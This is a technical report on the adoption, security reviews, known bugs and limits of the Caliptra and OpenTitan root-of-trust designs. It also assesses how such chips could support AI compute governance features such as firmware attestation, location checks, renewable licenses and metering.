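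Other suppliers have announced products with Caliptra, but there is less evidence that these have been manufactured. Axiado, which also makes server management chips, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option. Axiado reports that it demonstrated its version with servers based on AMD's Genoa and Turin processors, but Caliptra was in Axiado's product, so the demonstration isn't evidence that either AMD processor contains it. In an announcement carried by TechPowerUp, ScaleFlux describes its FC5116 as the first solid-state drive controller to integrate Caliptra.

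The larger storage makers are at an earlier stage, at least in public. Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop L.O.C.K., Caliptra 2.1's key protection for drives, but Bryankel doesn't name a drive that uses it. The CHIPS Alliance conference program for October 2026 lists a talk by Samsung engineers on what they have learned from trying to make L.O.C.K. meet FIPS requirements, which suggests that Samsung is preparing a product. The program also lists the work by Marvell engineers on distributing keys from Caliptra, but it doesn't name a Marvell chip that contains Caliptra.

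The table uses four stages. "Announced intent" means that a company plans to use Caliptra or is helping to develop it. "Design integration" means that the company says Caliptra is in a chip design. "Manufactured silicon" means that somebody has seen or tested the chip. "Confirmed shipment" means that customers are receiving the chip in volume.

| Company | Product | Stage supported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
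| Google | Own chips, unnamed | Design integration | Statement to Shah, 2024 |
| Microsoft | Own chips, unnamed | Announced intent | 2024 target in SemiAnalysis, general adoption claim in 2025 |
| AMD | Own chips, unnamed | Announced intent | Target of soon after 2024 in SemiAnalysis |
| Nvidia | None named | Announced intent | Founding member, no target date reported |
| ASPEED | AST2700 | Manufactured silicon | Chip on display in 2025 (ServeTheHome) |
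| ASPEED | AST1040, AST1080, AST1840 | Design integration | Company's claim in 2026 (Magazine Industry USA) |
| Axiado | Server management chips | Design integration | Company's account of a demonstration (Axiado) |
| ScaleFlux | FC5116 drive controller | Design integration | Company's claim (TechPowerUp) |
| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | None named | Announced intent | Joint development of L.O.C.K. (Bryankel) |
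| Marvell | None named | Announced intent | Work on key distribution (CHIPS Alliance) |

None of this evidence shows a company reaching the fourth stage. Some companies may be further along than their entries suggest, because chip makers don't always disclose which security blocks they use. The founders' chips in particular could contain Caliptra even if their marketing doesn't mention it.

### Why companies sell parts for a free core

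Caliptra is free, but it needs circuits that the project doesn't provide. Companies such as Rambus and PUFsecurity license ready-made security circuits, including noise sources, secure one-time-programmable memory and PUFs, that an integrator would otherwise have to design itself.

These parts are harder to share than RTL because they depend on the physical properties of a manufacturing process. Engineers can simulate the same Caliptra code anywhere, but a noise source that works in one process may be too predictable in another. An integrator therefore pays for both the circuit and someone else's measurements in the same process.

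Axiado's product illustrates how much a company may want to add to Caliptra. Axiado surrounds the core with memory, fuses and a PUF, which gives each chip's DICE identity a unique basis. It also adds its own security block, the Secure Vault, which handles firmware updates and recovery. Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware, but a fault in that firmware could still compromise the functions it controls.

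These products suggest that the work remaining after downloading Caliptra is mostly physical or specific to the host chip. An integrator can buy some of it, such as the noise source, if a supplier has already tested a version in the chip's manufacturing process. The bus connections, host firmware and layout aren't available ready-made because they depend on the rest of the chip.

The chip supplier Axiado also claims that having Caliptra on a chip helps customers' IT teams reduce code reviews, penetration tests and audits, because many companies have already examined the design. This claim is about buyers of finished chips, so it doesn't indicate how many months a chip designer would save. Even for buyers, the saving would apply mainly to the shared core, because they would still have to either examine the Secure Vault and the host firmware themselves or trust Axiado's tests.

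## Security reviews of both designs and the bugs they found

A company that reuses OpenTitan or Caliptra is relying on other people to have already found the serious bugs. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) described Caliptra as "OCP SAFE Audited" and "FIPS 140-3 Ready". NCC Group's 2023 audit report covers only the firmware of an unfinished version, and "FIPS 140-3 Ready" doesn't mean the design has been certified. How much checking the company could skip on a new chip depends on which parts of the design outsiders have examined and how much they missed.

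### NCC Group's review of Caliptra 0.9

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra in August 2023, about half a year before Caliptra 1.0. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists the version reviewed as 0.9. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review, with support from two colleagues. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) gives the scope as the boot ROM, the first firmware that the ROM starts, and the runtime firmware. The RTL was out of scope, though the consultants read parts of it to understand how the firmware used the hardware. They also briefly checked the elliptic-curve circuits for common mistakes and found none.

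They reported 26 findings. None was critical, two were high risk, five medium and six low. The other 13 were informational, which means they described weak design or inaccurate documentation, not current vulnerabilities. Eleven of the 26 were in the DICE Protection Environment, the code that derives identities for other parts of the host, and seven were in the ROM.

One high-risk finding was a logic error in the identity code, where a change to one identity could affect signatures belonging to another. The other was a race condition in the ROM. A malicious host could interfere while the ROM checked new firmware, so that the chip approved a clean version but ran a malicious one.

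NCC Group retested the code in the week of 9 October, finished by 13 October, and found a new medium-risk weakness. It was in code meant to resist glitches, which are brief disturbances that make a processor skip or misread an instruction. The Caliptra team fixed this weakness, which is included in the 26 findings, within days. The team fixed 25 of the 26. Kisliakov and colleagues write in their summary that the team correctly fixed every finding, but their table lists one informational finding as an accepted risk.

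The review took place before Caliptra 1.0 was finished, so the developers could correct all seven ROM findings by editing code. If a company had found the race condition after manufacturing its chips, it could not have patched the ROM.

The consultants couldn't read everything in thirty person-days. Hundreds of sections of Caliptra's firmware switch off some of Rust's memory-safety checks, and the consultants concentrated on those that outside input could reach. They found only one low-risk memory error in the whole review. They also had to work from an old edition of one specification because the current draft was private.

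The consultants were less satisfied with the protection against glitches. Developers had to mark each function that needed protection, and they had missed some important ones. Kisliakov and colleagues compared this approach to whack-a-mole and recommended hardware defenses, such as sensors that detect abnormal voltage. They also noted that registers and memories can keep their old contents after a warm reset, which was still an open problem. The bugs that Caliptra's maintainers fixed in 2026 also included race conditions and faulty reset handling, some of them in code that didn't exist in 2023.

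### What a S.A.F.E. report tells a buyer

NCC Group reviewed Caliptra under S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's review program. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that the reviewer in such a review starts with a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want and be able to do, and then works through up to three scopes. Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities in a component, scope 2 examines how components interact, and scope 3 tests resistance to physical attack. In one recent scope 3 review, NCC Group's testers tried to bypass secure boot by disturbing a device's main SoC, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

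IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends combining an RTL review of a root of trust with side-channel measurements and fault injection. The 2023 Caliptra review examined source code, including the code that defends against glitches, but included neither physical test. Caliptra existed only as a design at the time.

The vendor decides whether anyone outside sees the result. It receives a detailed report, fixes the issues it chooses to, and can then ask for a short public version, which may list open issues. The review has no pass mark, so knowing only that a product was audited is weak evidence of its security. A buyer has to read the short report to learn what the reviewer examined and what remained open.

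The report also applies to a particular product and firmware release. For a later release, the vendor describes the differences and the reviewer examines mainly the additions. Caliptra's additions since version 0.9 include the whole subsystem, the post-quantum accelerator and L.O.C.K., so the 2023 report can't support claims about version 2.x as a whole.

### Fraunhofer's tests of OpenTitan chips

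Manufactured OpenTitan chips have been physically tested, but much less is public about the results. In June 2026, lowRISC and Fraunhofer AISEC announced that Fraunhofer had evaluated both the engineering samples and the production silicon, working with design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton (lowRISC, 2026). The aim was to examine OpenTitan under a strong attack model before it went into servers and Chromebooks. Fraunhofer's laboratory offers side-channel measurements, fault injection and secure boot checks.

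According to the announcement, the work led to "several hardening measures and tooling improvements" that benefit future tapeouts and deployments. The announcement doesn't say how many weaknesses there were, how severe they were, or which changes reached the production chip. A weakness that the institute found in the engineering samples could still have led to a change in the production design, but a hardware weakness in the production chip could be fixed only in a later chip.

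Fraunhofer has also joined OpenTitan as a testing partner. This role gives Fraunhofer early access and makes its tests more useful to the developers, but it also makes Fraunhofer less independent than an evaluator with no role in the project. Fraunhofer's laboratory is certified for Common Criteria work, according to lowRISC, but that doesn't make these tests a Common Criteria evaluation of the chip.

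### How MJOLNIR searched for unknown bugs

The most detailed recent evidence comes from MJOLNIR, the automated bug-finding system that MacDonald and colleagues described in late 2026. It uses several language-model agents, which can search code and run tests:

1. One agent surveys the project and summarizes its architecture, its trust boundaries, and any deliberate safeguards that might look like mistakes.
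2. Other agents each examine one source file and report possible bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicates within the run.
4. A reviewing agent, with instructions to be skeptical, tries to reject each remaining finding.
5. For each survivor, an agent writes a test that should trigger the bug in the project's own simulator or test system.
6. The reviewing agent inspects the test and its output. An automatic check marks the bug as unverified if the test changed anything beyond test code.

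Maintainers then confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, though 10 of these were in OpenPRoT, a separate open-source project that provides firmware for root-of-trust chips on server boards.

| Target | Confirmed findings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 37, including repeats | 9 |
| Caliptra control-processor ROM and protocols | 9 | 1 |
| Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment | 0 | 1 |
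| OpenTitan's ROM_EXT firmware | 3 | 1 |
| Earl Grey's RTL | 5 | 1 |
| OpenPRoT platform services | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **64** | |

The 37 findings in Caliptra's runtime firmware include repeats, because they come from three runs with each of three language models and MacDonald and colleagues didn't remove duplicates between runs. When they matched findings by location, which is a rough method, the 24 confirmed findings from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came down to 16 distinct issues. The other two models contributed 13 confirmed findings, some of them repeats. The runs therefore probably found between 16 and 27 different bugs in the runtime firmware, which would make the total for all targets between 43 and 54.

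The true number could also be higher, because maintainers examined only 12 of the roughly 68 findings that Gemini 4 Argon produced over its three runs. They confirmed 10 of those 12.

#### What counts as a bug

MacDonald and colleagues count a bug as security-relevant if an attacker's input could defeat one of the project's security goals, or if the code lacks a safeguard that the project requires. They don't require a demonstrated attack on a real device.

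To protect against attackers who flip bits, OpenTitan's firmware stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two values differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit can't turn "false" into "true". Code that used 1 and 0 for a security decision might pass every test but could still count as a bug, because one well-aimed glitch might reverse the decision.

Caliptra's maintainers disagreed about how to treat such cases. The main reviewer judged 138 findings, including some from simpler systems that the study compared with MJOLNIR. A second reviewer judged 56 of the same findings, and a third judged nine. The first two reviewers agreed on only 51% of the 56, about as often as chance would predict. The second reviewer rejected 32 of them, compared with 15 for the main reviewer, because the second reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit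 a bug by itself.

MacDonald and colleagues then compared the 26 disputed findings with the source code and accepted 20 of them. Six of the 24 confirmed findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash depend on these decisions. The disagreement suggests that many of the confirmed findings describe missing safeguards, but the study doesn't report how many. The count of 64 is reasonable evidence that the code needed further work, but it doesn't reliably show how many ways there are to break into a chip.

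The study also wasn't independent of the projects. Lundin gives Caliptra as his affiliation, and he, MacDonald, Osorio and Trippel did the work while at Google, which helped found both OpenTitan and Caliptra. Osorio also works on Caliptra's verification, and Trippel helped write its rules for contributors. These ties gave the researchers expert knowledge of the code and access to maintainers. The researchers had an interest in showing that their tool worked, but it's less clear that they would want to exaggerate the number of bugs in projects they had helped to build.

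#### The five bugs in Earl Grey's RTL

The five RTL bugs are the strongest evidence against assuming that a published hardware design has already been checked enough. OpenTitan's developers had run tens of thousands of tests a night and manufactured two versions of the chip before a single automated scan found these bugs, which the maintainers accepted as new.

MJOLNIR produced a working test in simulation for all five bugs. Its tests can't verify a missing defense against glitches, so these bugs are probably more than missing glitch defenses. But each simulation covered only individual modules, and another part of the chip might prevent an attack. For example, maintainers rejected a finding on one of the Caliptra targets because the real RTL blocked the access the test needed, although the test had worked against a software stand-in for the hardware.

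MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details until the projects could fix the bugs, so outsiders can't tell whether the five affect the chip in today's Chromebooks. The developers have kept changing the public code since the production tapeout and may have introduced some of the bugs in those changes.

#### How many known bugs the system missed

A separate test used bugs that the projects already knew about. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed the 295 changes that Caliptra's developers made between firmware release 2.1.0, in March 2026, and 27 October. They found 34 fixes for security-relevant bugs in the core firmware. Five of the fixes were for bugs listed in CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities. Another 22 were for bugs that maintainers had fixed without a CVE entry, and the other seven added safeguards, such as erasing secrets after use. About 15 of the 34 involved missing authorization,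 weak authentication, faulty signature checks or race conditions.

MJOLNIR found 17 of them with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single agent without MJOLNIR's extra steps found at most 12 with Argon and seven with Flash. In MJOLNIR's Flash run, the first agents found 18 of the bugs, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight. MJOLNIR found no bugs in the DICE Protection Environment, but because it can miss bugs, this doesn't show that the code has none. NCC Group's consultants had found 11 problems there in 2023.

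Five runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the runtime firmware found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. A project that scans its code once will probably miss bugs that a second scan could find.

### Caspia's count of Caliptra hardware findings

NCC Group and MJOLNIR both concentrated on Caliptra's firmware, so their results are little evidence of how secure its hardware is. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells an RTL analysis tool, announced in May 2026 that it had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority items in Caliptra's RTL, which is over 300,000 lines long.

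Caspia made this claim in an announcement of its own product. It said it was sharing the findings with "the appropriate contacts", but didn't report that Caliptra's maintainers had confirmed any of them. It described only one group of findings, about control circuits that a fault might cause to jump to a protected state. Such a weakness could be real, but its importance depends on what else protects the circuit.

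An unconfirmed count of findings is hard to interpret because many of them may not be bugs. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, MJOLNIR's reviewing agent rejected between 47% and 97% of the initial candidate bugs, depending on the language model. Caspia's tool may be more accurate, but until maintainers respond, nobody can say how many of its roughly 60 findings are bugs. Caspia's announcement is a reason to have Caliptra's RTL independently reviewed, which neither NCC Group nor MJOLNIR has done.

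### Which bugs a firmware update can fix

In a chip that a customer already owns, a bug's location can matter more than its severity. The five bugs with CVE entries divide by location as follows.

| CVE number | Class of bug | Severity | Location | Remedy for a manufactured chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-5818 | Incorrect check of a function's result | High | Runtime firmware | Update |
| 2026-6458 | Incomplete authentication of encrypted data | Medium | Runtime firmware | Update |
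| 2026-7328 | Missing authorization | Medium | Runtime firmware | Update |
| 2026-11835 | Race condition | Medium | Boot ROM | New silicon, or protection by the host |
| 2026-11836 | Approval not tied to one device | Low | ROM and firmware | Update for the firmware, new silicon for the ROM |

The most severe of the five bugs could let an attacker bypass Caliptra's check of new firmware for the control processor during an update, according to Caliptra's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026). It is also among the easiest to fix, since it is in runtime firmware and releases 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 correct it. Caliptra's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) also concerns runtime firmware, so an update can correct that bug too.

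Caliptra's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a less severe bug that is harder to remove because it is in the boot ROM. An attacker who already controlled the control processor's firmware could change Caliptra's firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. Attestation would still report the approved version, so a remote verifier would not detect the change. The attack also requires memory that the host has left unprotected, so an integrator may be able to block it without changing the ROM. The entry lists ROM version 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed, so an integrator would have to ask the project which is correct.

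Caliptra's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a bug in both the ROM and the firmware. The bug could let someone with access to a company's debug-signing service use an approval for one device on another. An update fixes the firmware but not ROMs that have already been manufactured.

At least 10 of the 34 known bugs affected ROM code, going by the descriptions in the study and the CVE entries. An integrator could adopt a corrected ROM before tapeout, but once its chips were made it would need a new chip or a way for the host to prevent the attack. The three new OpenTitan bugs in ROM_EXT are in firmware that a manufacturer can replace. The five in the RTL can't be removed from a finished chip, although firmware can sometimes avoid using a faulty circuit.

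A firmware update helps only after each chip company has tested and signed it for its own product and each operator has installed it. The chip also has to reject the old version, or an attacker could reinstall it. A remote verifier can help by rejecting measurements of faulty firmware, unless the bug lets an attacker falsify those measurements.

### When many companies share one flaw

If every AI chip used Caliptra, one serious flaw could affect chips from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. An attacker could study the public code and use the same attack on several suppliers' chips. With separate designs, each attack would probably work on only one company's chips, so a data center with several suppliers would be less likely to lose all its protection at once.

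A shared design also gives competing companies a reason to look for bugs that affect them all. A security team at Nvidia found the high-severity flaw in Caliptra's runtime firmware, and the fix was then available to every company using the same release. If each company had written its own firmware, AMD's could have contained a similar mistake even without shared code, but Nvidia's team would have had little reason to look for it, and AMD's customers might never have learned of it.

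The advantages of sharing firmware probably outweigh the risk, as long as companies install updates quickly. The case for sharing the ROM and RTL is weaker because, although developers can correct the shared source once, each company has to manage the replacement of its own finished chips, and customers may keep using the old ones for years. Stronger pressure on suppliers to adopt one block would increase the number of chips affected by a permanent flaw.

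Tools such as MJOLNIR make this difference more important. A run on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost between about $8 and $180, and the code is public, so an attacker could afford many runs. Before manufacture, cheap scanning favors the developers, who can fix whatever they find. Afterwards, an attacker needs only one useful bug that the earlier scans missed. Keeping the design secret would slow the attacker, but it would also exclude most outside reviewers, and former employees or stolen files could still reveal it.

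Both projects now try to find bugs earlier. MJOLNIR checks proposed code changes in three root-of-trust repositories and scanned more than 800 of them over four months. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*, OpenTitan asks researchers to report problems privately first. Since September 2026, the policy has also covered reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

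### What a review of the block leaves open in the host

A review of Caliptra can't establish that a host chip uses it correctly. Kisliakov and colleagues point out that when the host loads Caliptra's firmware, the actual starting point for the measurements is the host's own code. Caliptra can't verify that code, and a review of Caliptra doesn't cover it.

The effect of a bug can also depend on the host chip. Caliptra's *CVE-2026-7328* describes a flaw that lets an attacker make Caliptra access addresses it hasn't checked. At minimum, this causes a denial of service, but the entry calls any further impact "integration-specific". The address might lead nowhere on one chip but to memory that holds something valuable on another. Reviewers of the shared code can't determine the full impact without seeing how the integrator connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

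A buyer would therefore want a review of the finished product as well. Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* reports that many companies combine Caliptra's trademark audit with a S.A.F.E. review. Such reviews are possible for AI chips. In 2023, Microsoft reported that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short public S.A.F.E. report, for its whole MI300X accelerator line. Microsoft's statement doesn't show that the MI300X contains Caliptra.

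#### Certification and its schedule

A FIPS or Common Criteria certificate for the block would likewise cover only the version and functions that the laboratory examined, not the host's other firmware, the wires that connect the block, or encryption that the host performs elsewhere. An integrator that keeps the block unchanged might still save time by reusing the documents and test results behind the certificate, but the laboratory would have to accept that the new chip preserves the conditions under which they were valid.

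Even within Caliptra, FIPS compliance in one function doesn't automatically extend to another. CHIPS Alliance says that L.O.C.K. and the rest of Caliptra differ under FIPS, and Samsung's engineers are working on how to resolve the differences. Marvell and Altera's key-distribution design would make Caliptra the only FIPS-certified source of encryption keys for the host chip, but the chip's other blocks would still have to receive and use the keys safely.

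Neither project seems to have published how long it takes to certify a chip that contains its design. Under FIPS 140-3, a government program validates the laboratory's results, and a company can't control how long that takes. Common Criteria also requires a certification body to check the laboratory's evaluation. Any fixed number of months for these steps would be a guess. A company planning a chip would need a current estimate from a laboratory, plus extra time for further questions or failed tests.

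### Does the chip match the public code?

Even a complete review of the RTL can't rule out flaws in the finished chip. A mistake or a deliberate change could enter when software turns the RTL into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the connections between them), during layout, or at the factory.

*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) studied the step from RTL to netlist, in which design software may remove the redundant circuits meant to detect faults and raise an alarm.

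Their tool, SYNFI, works on the netlist instead of the RTL. An engineer selects part of the circuit and specifies how many faults an attacker can cause and what kind. SYNFI then makes two copies of that part, inserts the faults into one, and converts the pair into a logical formula. A solver searches for a fault that changes the output without triggering an alarm, which would mean the protection is incomplete. If it finds none, that proves no such fault exists, but only for the selected part and the specified faults.

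Nasahl and colleagues found that a single fault in certain control circuits could break the security of OpenTitan's AES encryption block. They designed protections, confirmed with SYNFI that these worked, and added them to the project before Earl Grey's first tapeout. They also confirmed that existing protections worked in several other blocks, including the life-cycle controller. Most of the team worked for Google or lowRISC, so this was largely an internal check, but they examined a netlist from OpenTitan's commercial design process, which outsiders can't normally see.

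A netlist is closer to the chip than RTL, but it leaves out the physical layout and manufacturing. A later company that uses the same RTL with different software settings or a different cell library will produce a different netlist, so it has to repeat the analysis.

Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because a chip with a hidden circuit added by the manufacturer could still produce correct measurements and a valid signature. Physical tests such as Fraunhofer's can reveal behavior that doesn't match the design, but they could miss a circuit that reacts only to a secret input. To compare a chip with its layout directly, an inspector would need the confidential layout and would have to take samples apart, destroying them, to image their layers. The result would apply with certainty only to those samples.

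## Which AI governance features a root of trust supports

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) treats both OpenTitan and Caliptra as starting points for a processor that would check how an AI chip is used. Either design would be only part of that processor. The table divides four proposed governance features into steps and marks what each step needs. "Existing" means Caliptra or OpenTitan already has the function. "New hardware" means a circuit elsewhere in the accelerator (the AI chip). The markings are inferences from the published designs, and some accelerators may already contain part of the hardware marked as new.

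| Feature | Step | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting to approved firmware | Give the chip a certified identity | Existing |
| | Measure the accelerator's other firmware | New firmware in the host |
| | Sign the measurements | Existing |
| | Compare them with an approved list | Work outside the chip |
| Checking location by timed replies | Send a random challenge and time the reply | Work outside the chip |
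| | Carry the challenge to the root of trust quickly | New firmware in the host |
| | Sign the challenge with the chip's own key | Existing |
| Requiring a renewable license | Check the issuer's signature | Existing |
| | Reject expired, copied or reused licenses | New firmware |
| | Keep time while the power is off | New hardware |
| | Refuse to start the accelerator | New firmware, if the root of trust controls the boot |
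| | Stop an accelerator that is already running | New hardware |
| Metering or limiting computation | Count operations on one accelerator | New hardware, or access to existing counters |
| | Follow data between accelerators | New hardware on the data path |
| | Sign the total | Existing |
| | Halt at the limit | New hardware |

### Attesting to approved firmware

A root of trust provides most of what this feature needs, but neither design specifies who approves the firmware. Caliptra's own firmware must be signed by both the chip's vendor and its owner. According to CHIPS Alliance, the second signature lets the owner ensure that only authorized updates reach the device. If the host's fuses hold a hash of the owner's keys, Caliptra rejects any firmware that those keys haven't signed.

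This arrangement protects the owner from a careless or hostile vendor. It also lets the owner veto an update that adds a rule. A regulator has no key, but it could ask the vendor to sign only compliant firmware, and attestation would show whether the owner had installed it. That would be enough for an agreement based on verification, but not for one that the chip itself had to enforce.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that a chip accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The chip hashes the update, checks each signature against its list of parties, and counts the valid ones, ignoring duplicates. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 5, for example, two parties acting together could neither impose a change nor block one.

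This check would be easy to add to Caliptra's updatable firmware, but it would not be binding, because the boot ROM would still accept any firmware with valid vendor and owner signatures. The vendor and owner could together install a version without the check. A remote verifier would detect the new measurement, but the chip would still run. To prevent this, the integrator would have to put the check in the ROM before tapeout.

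Approved firmware can also run a forbidden workload. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to extend attestation to the software that runs on the firmware, which Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing. The processor and accelerator use built-in keys to sign a record of the code and data that the developer loads. An auditor with the full logs can then check them against the signed record. But the owner can still run other software that keeps no record, so this method can't rule out work the owner chooses not to declare.

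### Checking location by timed replies

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

`distance ≤ c × (t_total − t_sign) / 2`

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and *t_sign* is the shortest time the chip could take to sign. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds and signing takes at least 2, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. It is probably much closer, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber and cables rarely run straight.

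The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a distant chip can't pass as a nearby one. However, a chip that is where its owner says it is can fail the test if its network is slow. A circle with a radius of 1,500 kilometers may cover several countries, so the regulator would need landmarks close to the data centers it wants to check. Slow signing widens the circle, since every extra millisecond that the landmark can't safely subtract adds 150 kilometers to the radius.

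The test locates the signing key, which may not be in the accelerator. If the key is in a discrete chip such as Earl Grey, a smuggler could leave that chip running in an approved data center and send the accelerator elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne say more generally that an attacker may be able to separate retrofitted hardware from the accelerator. Caliptra in a server's management controller has this weakness too. A root of trust built into the accelerator avoids it, as long as nobody can extract the key.

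A smuggled chip doesn't have to reply to a location check. The regulator would have to treat silence as a warning and investigate, although many silent chips would be broken, in storage, or in data centers with no outside connection. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could instead stop working when it can't confirm that it is near a landmark, which would make the check a kind of license.

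### Requiring a renewable license

With a renewable license, the accelerator works only for a limited time unless an authorized party extends its permission. Petrie and Aarne cite three papers from 2024 for the idea: *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization; *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; and Petrie's own paper on licensing through firmware. These proposals and the 2025 reports share some authors, so they aren't fully independent.

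The issuer signs a license that names the chip, the permitted period and the oldest firmware version allowed. The chip checks the signature and compares its own firmware version with that minimum. If the license has expired or the firmware is too old, the chip stops working. An owner who wants to keep using the chip therefore has to install firmware updates that contain new rules, even though Caliptra's two-signature scheme would otherwise let the owner refuse them.

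Caliptra and OpenTitan already have the circuits to check a license's signature. Rejecting an old license is harder for a design without its own rewritable permanent memory. Earl Grey can record the latest license in its internal flash, but Caliptra and Darjeeling would need protected storage in the host. The chip could instead put a fresh random number in each request and accept only a reply that contained it. That would need no storage, but the chip would have to get a new license every time it lost power.

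Keeping time is also difficult, because a clock that keeps the date without external power needs a battery and protection against tampering. Firmware can count clock cycles while the chip runs, and Petrie and Aarne accept such a counter as an alternative, though an owner could secretly leave chips idle to save up operating time. They suggest usage reports as a possible remedy.

A root of trust can more easily prevent a chip from starting than stop one that is already running. In subsystem mode, Caliptra approves the host's firmware at boot, so new firmware could make that approval depend on a license. However, a data-center chip may then run for months without a restart, and to stop it the root of trust would need control of a reset, a clock or the data path. On existing accelerators, the manufacturer might be able to program an internal management processor to stop the chip. That would avoid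 new hardware, but the security of this approach would depend on a proprietary processor that outsiders can't easily inspect.

Shorter licenses let new rules take effect sooner but put more work on operators. If a license lasts three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. The license can arrive by any channel, so an isolated data center could receive it through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction.

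Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. It would reassure owners who feared being cut off for political reasons. But the level is hard to choose, because a high one would leave the issuer with little leverage and a low one wouldn't reassure owners. If this permanent fallback had a security flaw, the issuer couldn't fix it without the owner's cooperation.

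### Metering or limiting computation

Rules for AI training often use the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps, as a rough measure of a model's capabilities. An accelerator can count its own operations with performance counters or estimate them from its power use. But a large model is trained on thousands of accelerators, so finding its total also requires working out which of their operations contributed to that model.

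Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass. It would count as follows:

1. The accelerator restarts with empty memory, and the interlock creates a session number with a count of zero.
2. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its list of sessions and their counts.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own list. For a session it already has, it keeps the higher count.
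4. The sum of the list is the number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

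A developer could try to hide earlier work by saving a partly trained model and loading it as if it were ordinary data. The interlock would therefore record a hash of incoming data, and an auditor would have to vouch for the data or confirm that it had existed for some time. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10^27 operations would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

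Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan could verify an accelerator's computation alone. Caliptra's small processor has no access to that computation. Petrie and Aarne would like a checking processor that can repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can verify samples of the results. They also want hardware that encrypts network traffic at 800 gigabits per second or more, and storage for months of logs.

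Encryption alone could use a noticeable share of the accelerator's resources. For an Nvidia H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate about 0.5% of its computing power for traffic over PCIe (the server's general-purpose connection), 3% for the faster links between accelerators, and 11% for all traffic to and from its main memory. Dedicated circuits could encrypt more efficiently. Partly because of these figures, they recommend starting with the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider network. The controller is already on a data path, often contains encryption hardware, and can come from a different manufacturer than the accelerator.

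A cruder limit that would need less is for accelerators to encrypt their traffic for a fixed list of partners, so that a chip outside the list couldn't join the training run. Petrie and Aarne compare this to the "Fixed Set" idea in RAND's paper. A fixed list limits the size of a cluster but not how long it runs, so an owner could still perform a very large computation by running the cluster for longer.

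In all four features, the root of trust protects keys and signs statements. For metering, the statement depends on measurements from hardware that neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra has designed.

### When the owner is the adversary

A cloud company that buys a chip with Caliptra wants protection from thieves, malicious customers and tampering in the supply chain, and has no reason to attack its own chip. But under a governance rule, the owner may have the most to gain from a false report, and it has the chip in its own building for years.

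For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker controls all the changeable firmware on the host, including Caliptra's own. It also assumes full access to the chip's pins. Caliptra would therefore have real defenses against an owner who attacked through software or from outside the package. But the threat model excludes attacks that open the package or remove layers of the chip, and CHIPS Alliance only recommends countermeasures against glitches and power measurements.

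This limit is reasonable for a cloud company, since an intruder would rarely have the time and equipment to take a server chip apart. A state has laboratories that can do so, and it can buy many copies of the same chip and destroy some for practice. If it extracted a secret from the layout that all the copies share, that would help it attack the rest. A state that obtained a chip's identity key could sign false measurements, or answer a landmark's challenge from an approved building while the accelerator was elsewhere.

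Some of Caliptra's protections also favor the chip's owner over a regulator. After delivery, an owner can program random values into the chip's fuses, and Caliptra uses them to derive a new identity that a thief who copied the factory secret can't reproduce. The owner is supposed to register this identity during installation and check later certificates against it. A regulator could rely on that registration only if it took part in the installation, because otherwise the owner would be vouching for itself.

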